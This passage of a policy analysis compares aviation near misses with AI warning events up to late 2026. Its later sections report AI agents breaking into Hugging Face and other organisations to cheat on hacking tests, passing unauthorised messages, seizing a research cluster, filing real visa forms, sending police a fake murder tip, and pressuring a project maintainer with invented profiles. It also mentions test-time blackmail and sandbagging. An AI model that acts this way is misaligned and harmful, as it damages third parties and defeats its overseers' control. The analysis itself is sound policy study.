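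Changing the equipment on aircraft has taken much longer. The jet carried a collision-avoidance system of the kind Congress required after the 1986 Cerritos crash. The system warned the crew of traffic about 20 seconds before the collision, but it doesn't tell pilots to climb or descend when they are below 900 feet on approach to landing. A newer technology, ADS-B In, receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast and shows them to the pilot. In an NTSB simulation, it gave the first warning 59 seconds before the collision. The NTSB had long recommended it, but in November 2024, two months before the crash, the FAA declined to add any ADS-B requirements.

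The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, and the House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, in April 2026. ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) describes the House bill as more comprehensive because it tried to address all 50 of the NTSB's recommendations. Ryan's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (2026) reported that the NTSB was still pressing the two chambers to reconcile their bills in July. The rules for military aircraft were especially difficult to reconcile.

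Congressional leaders announced a compromise on December 7, 2026. Walsh (2026), in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, lists the main terms:

- Aircraft that must already broadcast their position would also need ADS-B In by the end of 2031.
- Military aircraft could no longer turn off their broadcasts on routine or training flights by calling them sensitive missions. The Black Hawk had not been broadcasting, although it was on a training flight.
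- The FAA would review helicopter routes nationwide, decide whether they are safe and report its findings to Congress.

Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) adds that an expert panel would assess how the FAA manages safety.

When the leaders announced the deal, neither chamber had voted on the final text. The leaders expected to attach it to a year-end package, possibly the bill to fund the government, so supporters were again relying on legislation that Congress had to pass by a deadline. More than 22 months after the collision, the equipment requirement was still only a formal proposal, whereas Congress had passed the 1987 law within 16 months of Cerritos. The victims' families had made many trips to the Capitol to press for the reforms, and an averted incident leaves no bereaved families to do this.

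### Collecting, publicising and having to act

The FAA already had enough data to find the danger before the Washington collision, so collecting more would probably not have prevented it. It lacked a clear threshold at which somebody had to respond. The NTSB found that the FAA had no standard measure of when two aircraft were "too close", so its reviewers relied on their own judgement. The FAA was required to review helicopter routes every year, but apparently nobody outside the agency checked that it did.

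Publicizing the close encounters might have helped by letting families, journalists and members of Congress ask why the route was still open. The NTSB now wants the FAA to define close encounters objectively and publish a database of where they happen. However, the Army made little use of the data that was already public, and the counts published in the 1980s had not been enough without the Cerritos crash. Thousands of encounters without a collision might also have reassured readers.

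In San Francisco, by contrast, the public knew almost everything that investigators did. The NTSB could recommend a warning system for every major airport, but the FAA was free to limit its immediate response to one airport. Publicity had more effect in 2023 and 2024, when it coincided with a renewal bill that Congress could not postpone forever. The deadline doesn't fully explain the difference, because some remedies were also less disruptive than others. A longer recording inconveniences almost nobody, while moving a helicopter route affects the military, the police and air ambulances.

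The NTSB's other proposal on information would require the FAA to tell the operators involved about a close encounter while the data still exist. This proposal is less prominent but may be more useful for preventing the next accident. An operator that had been told could not claim ignorance, but it would not have to act. The compromise bill goes further for helicopter routes by requiring the FAA to decide whether each route is safe and defend its findings to Congress. The FAA could still collect reports of other kinds of close call without responding to them.

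## AI warnings without a disaster, 2022 to June 2026

Aviation officials can compare a close call with decades of crashes. AI has had no comparable disaster, so people who want rules for it have had to argue from smaller failures and from what new models can do.

US officials were at first far more interested in what AI could do than in the harm it had caused. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, studied 63 federal documents on AI policy from 2016 to 2020. Nearly 96% of the focusing events in them were technical advances, military rivalry, industry adoption of AI and similar developments. (Schiff defines focusing events more loosely than Birkland does.) Only 10 documents mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest, although there had already been wrongful arrests, sexist hiring software and self-driving car crashes.

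Most of these documents came from executive agencies, so the study can't show what influenced Congress. But the next two bursts of federal policymaking also began when a company showed what a new model could do.

### The ChatGPT window

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had 100 million users within about two months. Politicians could try it themselves, and advocates of AI safety rules saw a policy window even though ChatGPT had not caused a disaster.

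In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to test their most powerful models and share the results with the government before release. President Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to make developers guard against catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. A narrower state law, enacted a year later, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

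The European Union went further by adding duties for general-purpose models to its AI Act. The European Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, so legislators already had a bill to amend when ChatGPT appeared. The duties have applied since August 2025.

Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argues that safety advocates tried to do too much with this window. The most serious risks had not yet appeared, so regulation would have imposed costs on companies long before anyone noticed a benefit. In fighting SB 1047, its opponents got to know each other and learned which arguments worked. Some advocates had also made AI-designed pathogens sound more imminent than the evidence later suggested, which hurt their credibility. Leicht thinks advocates should have concentrated on government institutes that test AI models, because these met little resistance and could advise politicians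 when the next window opened.

Events since then have partly supported this advice. The US AI Safety Institute survived the change of president, though it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it could still review models in 2026. But the European duties came from the early push for binding rules that Leicht criticises. California also passed its narrower law only a year after the veto, so the defeat of SB 1047 evidently did not ruin the chances of later bills there.

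### The case for waiting for a warning shot

Many people who worry about AI expect governments to act only after a "warning shot", an AI failure that alerts people to greater dangers without being a catastrophe itself. The term covers averted incidents, but some writers also use it for small disasters, and others for demonstrations such as ChatGPT.

The argument is mainly about politics. A politician who regulates a predicted danger imposes definite costs for uncertain benefits, while one who regulates after a failure can point to something that happened. After a failure, politicians might seriously consider measures that seem hopeless now, such as a pause in development. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said that much stronger action may eventually be justified, but that it will depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger and enough detail to write rules.

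Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, make a similar case about international rules. They think that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding agreements on AI close to impossible at present, and that such agreements have rarely come from foresight alone. The Chernobyl nuclear disaster led to international safety conventions, for example, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter capital requirements for banks. In their view, four things determine whether a crisis produces effective governance:

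- whether people see the incident as a shared threat or an isolated failure;
- whether somebody has accepted authority to make decisions quickly;
- whether institutions and procedures for coordination already exist;
- whether the main players have enough reason to keep the reforms in place.

These historical cases all involved serious harm, so they offer little direct evidence that an averted incident would be enough. Even the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack, which was much less destructive than Chernobyl, infected more than 200,000 computers within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Wilkinson and colleagues also studied only crises, so they could not compare these cases with agreements that governments reached without a crisis.

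The Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, is a good counterexample because governments signed it without waiting for a public disaster. In 1974 two chemists proposed that chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the layer, and the industry resisted regulation for a decade. Scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the treaty two years later. By then the United Nations had set up a forum for negotiations, and DuPont had developed profitable substitutes for the chemicals. AI companies have no equivalent substitute to sell, which probably makes them harder to win over.

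A contained incident can also have a delayed effect. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the US nuclear industry set up an institute whose members inspected each other's plants. Operators around the world copied this model after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986.

### Why a warning might fail

Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, doubts that a useful warning will come. If safeguards stop most criminals from misusing AI, the first people to get past them may be a determined, well-funded group that does enormous damage, with no smaller disaster beforehand. Leicht also thinks that near misses have very little political influence. If an AI agent ordered a dangerous pathogen and the seller became suspicious at the last moment, specialists would discuss the case for years, but it might never make the national news.

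People may also fail to connect a disaster with AI. If an AI system running intensive-care equipment killed patients in several hospitals, people might at first blame a power cut in one and a faulty update in another. By the time investigators found the real cause, the public might have lost interest. Leicht expects the same problem with cyberattacks, which look much alike whether or not the attackers used AI, and recommends investing in ways to identify AI's role quickly. When a developer discloses an averted incident, by contrast, nobody has to work out whose model was responsible.

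But even a clear warning can look harmless. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. It could not carry out the threats, so people shared them as jokes and Microsoft adjusted the software. This is the "resilient" reading of a near miss that Tinsley and Dillon describe. It was a reasonable judgement of that chatbot, but a less reasonable guide to what a more capable one might do.

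Finally, the response could be bad. Leicht's example is a fake video that causes a stock market panic. Legislators might pass rules about fake videos, settle into fixed positions on AI and become harder to persuade when a more serious failure occurs. Aviation history gives some reason to doubt this, since Congress has returned to collision warnings after separate crashes decades apart. An attack could also increase support for AI if people conclude that only better AI can defend them.

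### The disclosures of 2025

Developers and researchers published many worrying test results in 2025. In May, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 had threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. In other tests, models cheated on tasks or deliberately did badly when researchers measured their abilities.

In November Anthropic disclosed a contained incident outside the laboratory. Hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool to spy on companies and government agencies, and the AI had carried out most of the operation by itself. Anthropic said it had detected the campaign in September, about two months before the disclosure.

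Neither the tests nor the spying campaign led to a federal rule on AI models. Trump instead signed an executive order against state AI laws in December, about four weeks after Anthropic's announcement. His AI adviser, David Sacks, had already accused the company in October of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to the law firm Jones Walker. A company that favours regulation may therefore find it hard to persuade sceptics by reporting its own incidents.

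### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

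Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. Instead it gave access to major technology companies, a bank and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software first. Anthropic was trying to keep a serious hazard from causing harm, although it expected other developers to build similar models before long. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June.

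Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing Mythos as extraordinarily capable, but officials did not have to rely on its word. The National Security Agency (NSA) was soon using the model to look for flaws in Microsoft's products, according to Platformer. The announcement may have influenced officials so much more than the spying campaign had because the government could judge the model for itself and depended on the software involved.

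The administration's main decisions followed within three months:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Project Glasswing |
| April 30 | The administration blocks Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access |
| May | Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to give the government early access to their models |
| May 21 | Trump calls off the signing of an executive order on AI |
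| June 2 | Trump signs a weaker version, and Anthropic announces about 150 more Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department restricts foreign access to two Anthropic models |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department withdraws the restrictions |

### The executive order of June 2

The White House nearly abandoned the first draft of the order. On May 21, it cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks, who had by then left the adviser's job, had called Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's fear that voluntary reviews could become a licensing system. Trump said he did not want to do anything that would endanger the country's lead over China.

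The draft would have let developers give the government access 90 days before release. Trump signed the new version privately, after cutting the period to at most 30 days. The order, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to design the following arrangement:

1. The NSA runs a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and its director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
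2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The order also states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence for new models. Trump had adopted a policy that created no binding rule for developers.

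The timing suggests that Mythos helped cause the order. In December the administration was trying to prevent state regulation, and by May it was considering reviews of new models. Platformer attributes the change to Mythos, and The Week's *AI* lists the model first among three causes. Frazier and Rozenshtein also mention reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gained influence over AI policy after Mythos appeared.

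The order's content is further evidence. It measures models by their hacking ability, not by their tendency to deceive or to help build weapons. It also gives trusted partners early access so they can repair their systems, much as Project Glasswing did.

Still, the order does not mention Mythos, Anthropic or any incident, and Trump had other reasons to act. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had publicly asked for mandatory testing a few days before the cancelled ceremony. Trump's poll numbers were falling, and many voters were angry about data centres. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the order was not much of a change, because it relied on broad executive discretion, as Trump's other policies had.

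Mythos was probably the main reason the administration took up the subject that spring and focused on hacking. Biden's order had already included the idea of reviewing models before release, so that idea did not come from Mythos. Mythos also did not determine how strong the new order would be, since a phone call was enough to stop the first draft.

Supporters of a stronger order also lacked a relevant example, because the public did not yet know about the Gemini breaches, which happened while the White House was debating the draft. It is unclear whether news of the breaches would have changed Trump's mind, but they would have shown that the danger was not limited to one company's unreleased model.

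### The export controls on Anthropic

On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to any foreign citizen, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

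The link to an averted incident is more direct here than with the executive order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration said it acted because Amazon had raised concerns about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and Anthropic had not taken the concerns seriously. Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the letter mentioned the danger that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

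Anthropic disputed that there had been much danger to avert. It understood that someone had asked Fable to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, Fable had found a few minor, known flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could also find. It also said nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to harm.

A quarrel between the government and Anthropic may also have contributed. The administration had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk" because Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. But the government also got OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 that month, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). Hostility to Anthropic can't explain that request, so the government's concern about security was probably genuine.

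The restrictions became binding immediately, without a disaster or a vote in Congress. The Commerce Department could move quickly because it already had the powers it used, as the White House did when it paused funding for gain-of-function research in 2014. It also acted before the public had heard about the jailbreak. An averted incident evidently does not need publicity to lead to a binding order, provided that it reaches officials with the power and will to act. The controllers who warned the FAA about the helicopter route in Washington did not reach such officials.

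But the decision was hard to judge because the warning was secret. The Commerce Department did not publish its letter, so outsiders could not weigh the danger against the harm of withdrawing a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. On June 26 the department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it removed the remaining restrictions on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was not immediately clear what had changed, so other developers could not learn from the episode which safeguards would satisfy the government.

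The restrictions were also an order to one company and lasted 18 days. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that, without an orderly process, the White House would improvise under pressure and probably overreach. The export controls came 17 days after their article, while agencies were still designing the voluntary framework. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August, after the Hugging Face breach had become public, but the administration had still not released it by mid-October.

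## The AI incidents disclosed in 2026 and how they became public

The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models on June 30, 2026. By then, AI agents at OpenAI (running copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves) had been reaching the internet without permission for about five weeks. An OpenAI team had noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who later handled the company's response did not understand its significance.

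### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It left out some of the safeguards in its public products because it wanted to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to keep the tests isolated from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the main events:

1. In late May, an internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.
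2. On July 4, heavy activity by the agents makes an internal service fail. Security staff repair it, and the tests resume.
3. From July 10, agents looking for the answers to a hacking test use leaked credentials to break into Hugging Face.
4. On July 16, Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has broken into its systems.
5. On July 19, a security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to begin stopping the tests.
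6. On July 20, OpenAI connects the activity to the break-in. It tells Hugging Face and the public the next day.

The agents were cheating on the test, and no human had told them to attack anyone. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the breach.

The known damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI later added that the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private test data into a public dataset. In updates to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

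The attack was much larger than people first thought. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the independent evaluation organisation METR found that about 700 agents had taken part over six days, instead of one or two.

Hugging Face, the victim, contained much of the incident itself when its security staff detected and stopped the intrusion on its systems. OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. The company says the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

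### How one disclosure led to others

Anthropic began searching its own test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. All three cases happened in tests built by Irregular, the supplier that also tested Gemini.

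In the most serious case, a model took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Another model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site removed it about an hour later. In the third case, the model stopped after it concluded that its target was real. When Anthropic published, it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

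Anthropic found a fourth breach in August while gathering records for METR. SecurityWeek reports that the breach dated from January and that the first search had missed a batch of records. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it had said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had been told they were in a simulation. In a later assessment, it said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When its researchers re-ran parts of one incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

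This weakens the view that the breaches were largely one supplier's mistake. Irregular's badly configured tests gave the models a way out, but the models were also too prone to use it, so a regulator would have reason to look at both the tests and the models.

Other organisations published cases in early August. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs, according to Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar describes the worst case, in which an agent invented online profiles to pressure a person overseeing a software project into accepting malicious code. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that the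 institute was building new controls on internet access for its tests. OpenAI reported a second case, in which a model hacked a real website after an outside laboratory mistakenly gave it internet access.

Meta followed with a disclosure on August 5. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay) reports that one of Meta's models had hacked another company during a test by Irregular. Google's breaches happened earlier but became public only in September.

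### Incidents on government websites

On June 18, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal that publishes statistics on health spending and drug subsidies. The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24, after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it.

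The next day OpenAI said its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, though it had found no evidence that any site was compromised. The research lab Transluce separately reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a website of the Education Department's civil rights office. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models a day later.

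Anthropic's two best-known government cases were odd rather than destructive. In one, Anthropic had asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model filed 20 incomplete applications, none of which the department processed.

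In a tip dated July 18, another model gave Philadelphia police false information about an unsolved murder, posing as someone who might know about the case. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the tip was filtered as spam and never reached the staff who check tips. The police said their safeguards did not make the matter less serious, because unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators". If the tip had passed the filter, detectives might have spent time on a false lead.

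### How long the incidents stayed unknown

The table lists the main cases by date, as far as the dates are known. Where only the month of an event is known, the lag is a range. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) is the source for the split of the visa forms between May and August.

| Incident | Event | Detected | Notice to those affected | Made public, and by whom | Lag in days |
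| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic model breaches an outside system | January | August | No date given | After August 31, by Anthropic | More than 210 |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | July 24 | July 27 | July 30, by Anthropic | 91–120 for the earliest |
| Google model breaches three companies | May | May or late July (accounts differ) | No date given | September 18, by Google after a newspaper inquiry | 110–140 |
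| Anthropic model files 20 visa forms | May (1) and August (19) | No date given | Early October | October 9, by Anthropic | 131–161 for the first |
| OpenAI agent enters Australian health statistics portal | June 18 | No date given | No date given | September 24, by the prime minister | 98 |
| OpenAI models breach Hugging Face | From July 10 | By July 16 (Hugging Face), July 19 (OpenAI) | July 21 | July 16, by Hugging Face; July 21, by OpenAI | 6, or 11 until OpenAI's role was known |
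| Anthropic model sends false tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9, by the police and Anthropic | 83 |
| Meta model breaches a company | No date given | No date given | No date given | August 5, by Meta | Unknown |

A long lag can result from late discovery, without the company hiding anything. In the Philadelphia case, 72 of the 83 days passed before Anthropic discovered the tip. Anthropic told the police nine days later, and the public heard two days after that. Anthropic disclosed its first three breaches six days after finding them, although the earliest was at least three months old.

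A law that set a disclosure deadline running from discovery would therefore have done little about most of Anthropic's delay. To shorten it, a law would have to require companies to monitor their tests, or at least review the records soon afterwards. But if Google knew in May, as one account says, nearly all of its delay came from a decision not to publish.

The companies also supply most of the discovery dates, and they have an interest in reporting late ones. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual activity before July 23, and whether anyone was responsible for reading the network logs. Anthropic's first reply had not addressed the question. For OpenAI, the discovery date could be July 19, when the alert went off, or late May, when a team first saw the warning signs.

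### Policy activity during the lags

The Gemini breaches were still unknown when President Trump signed the executive order on June 2, and so were breaches by Anthropic's models. Those models had broken into outside systems in January and April, and one had filed the first visa form. Anthropic did not know about its models' breaches either.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23 and cited the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that the draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face's announcement. The breach could not have inspired the draft, but it gave the sponsors a much better moment to introduce it.

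Officials responded quickly once incidents were public. After OpenAI's announcement, a House subcommittee asked the company for a briefing and a group of state attorneys general told it to preserve records, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. The visa forms and the false tip had no visible effect on policy for months. Anthropic published them on October 9, and the same day *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that the White House had responded by demanding incident reports.

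No policy activity can be traced to any of these incidents while it was unknown, since officials can't respond to incidents they don't know about. The more useful question is whether an incident has less influence when it is disclosed late. The Hugging Face breach had the shortest lag before disclosure and drew an immediate response in Congress, but it was also the first case of its kind and one of the most serious, so the short lag may have contributed little to that response.

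Officials can also learn of an incident privately, as they did before the June export controls. If a government learned of a breach and did not disclose it, outsiders would not see any policy activity under way.

### Failures stopped inside a laboratory

Every case in the table affected an outside organisation, so somebody other than the developer could in principle have noticed, as Hugging Face did. When a failure stays inside a developer's laboratory, the public depends entirely on the developer to disclose it.

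OpenAI had several such failures. In May and June, its agents passed messages to one another in research systems where OpenAI had not allowed them to communicate. In July, while OpenAI was still unaware of the Hugging Face breach, agents also gained full control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI says these events did not affect customer data or its products.

The late-May warning came about six weeks before the breach, roughly as long as the time between the United Airlines near miss and the crash of TWA flight 514. United at least warned its own pilots, whereas OpenAI did not communicate the warning effectively even within the company. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a test.

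There are probably many more internal cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. The public cases are a poor measure of how often safeguards fail, as with near misses in other industries.

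### What the law required before October 2026

California's SB 53, the narrower law that followed the veto of SB 1047, has applied since January 1, 2026. Large developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law covers four kinds of event:

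- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. Catastrophic here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

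Nobody is known to have been hurt in the 2026 incidents, so only the fourth category could apply. The Hugging Face breach is the best candidate, because the agents got around OpenAI's controls. But a company could argue that the agents had not deceived anyone, or that stealing test answers does not show a catastrophic risk. Anthropic says its models never tried to hide what they had done, which would probably exclude its four breaches.

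New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. It does not take effect until January 1, 2027, so it covered none of these incidents.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to one of these outcomes:

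- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A code of practice helps companies show that they comply. It adds deadlines, including five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach that involves the company's model. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. The duty to report already applied at the time of the Hugging Face breach, but the Commission could not fine these developers until August 2, 2026.

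OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, but Herbosch and Bastians (2026) warn in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that similar future incidents may not be reportable.

The Act likely has a gap for unreleased models, because its duties apply to models that a company puts on the EU market. The model mainly responsible for the breach was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part, so the AI Office had a clearer claim to be notified. If a prototype had acted alone, a company could have argued that the Act did not apply. That would be a problem because nobody yet knows what the newest models can do, which is why developers test them before release.

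The other gap concerns harm. Hugging Face lost control of servers and credentials, but many breaches would do less damage. A false tip in a spam folder or an unprocessed visa form would be very hard to call a serious incident under the Act.

None of the three laws covers near misses, except for the few that fit California's category for deception. The EU's rules for chemical plants are stricter and ask governments to pass on instructive near misses. US agencies defined a near miss for AI in guidance published in October, but the guidance is voluntary.

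The Kill Switch Act would not close the gap. Its reporting duty covers a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage, and only when they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill's sponsors used the Hugging Face breach as their example, but it happened during a test, so the reporting rule would probably not have covered it. The breaches in Irregular's environments also happened during tests.

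### Confidential reporting or publication

The main argument for confidentiality is that it encourages candour. As Hoefer points out, a good incident report sets out what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. That information would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher, so lawyers may advise a company to write as little as possible. Pilots similarly kept quiet before NASA took over handling their reports.

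Publication can also expose the victims. Anthropic did not name the organisations its models had entered, and it withheld most of the records to protect those organisations. OpenAI reported the flaws its agents had exploited to the software's maker so that the maker could fix them. Publishing the full details of a flaw before it is fixed would help real attackers.

Confidential warnings might have prevented some of the breaches, if Irregular is right that they shared a cause. The letter from Casar's office dates one of Anthropic's incidents to June. If Google or Irregular knew about the Gemini breaches in May, a private message to the other developers could have led them to check their tests before June.

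The argument for publication depends largely on what happened after July 21, when OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its records and urge other laboratories to do the same. Without the announcement, the organisations whose systems Anthropic's models had entered might still not know about the intrusions. A confidential report to a regulator could have had this effect only if the regulator had passed the warning on.

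Outsiders also corrected the companies' accounts. METR's investigation raised the reported number of agents at Hugging Face from a handful to hundreds, and Anthropic discovered its January breach while gathering records for METR. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency", including details of the attack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Companies that publish voluntarily can choose what to leave out. OpenAI published a long technical report in August, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that it still had not disclosed everything.

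These arguments mostly apply at different times. Confidentiality matters most in the first days, when the flaw is unfixed and the facts are uncertain. Anthropic's July explanation shows how an early account can mislead. Once the flaw is fixed, the remaining reason for secrecy is legal risk. A law could reduce that risk by limiting how courts may use the reports, as the 1998 law on Y2K disclosures did for statements about readiness. A rule could require immediate private notice to victims, regulators and other developers, followed by publication on a set date.

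California's law provides much more confidentiality. It exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year. The summaries could indicate how often things go wrong, but they will count only incidents that meet the law's definition, which would probably have excluded most of the 2026 cases.

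## What governments did after the 2026 AI disclosures

Two days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, two members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill that would let the US government order AI models to be shut down. Officials elsewhere also responded quickly, but by early December none of these responses had brought into force a new general duty for AI developers. The table shows the highest of the five stages each response had reached.

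| Response | Date in 2026 | Highest stage | Legal effect so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July 23 | Formal proposal | None |
| State attorneys general's letter and subpoenas | August 3 to September 30 | Official agenda | OpenAI must answer the subpoenas |
| EU requests for information | From August 24 | Official agenda | Enforces a law already in force |
| Two California laws on outside assessment and audits | September 9 | Adoption | Main deadlines in 2028 and 2029 |
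| Talks on a bipartisan Senate bill | September | Official agenda | None |
| White House task force's demand for disclosure | October 9 | Official agenda | Unclear |
| Federal guidance on AI incidents | October 16 | Official agenda | None, because it is voluntary |
| MONITOR Act and revised FRONTIER Act | By December 4 | Formal proposal | None |

### Congress from July to December

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that a company without a way to shut its model down could face penalties of up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed a shutdown order up to $20 million a day. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks, would decide which companies, models and incidents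 the law covered.

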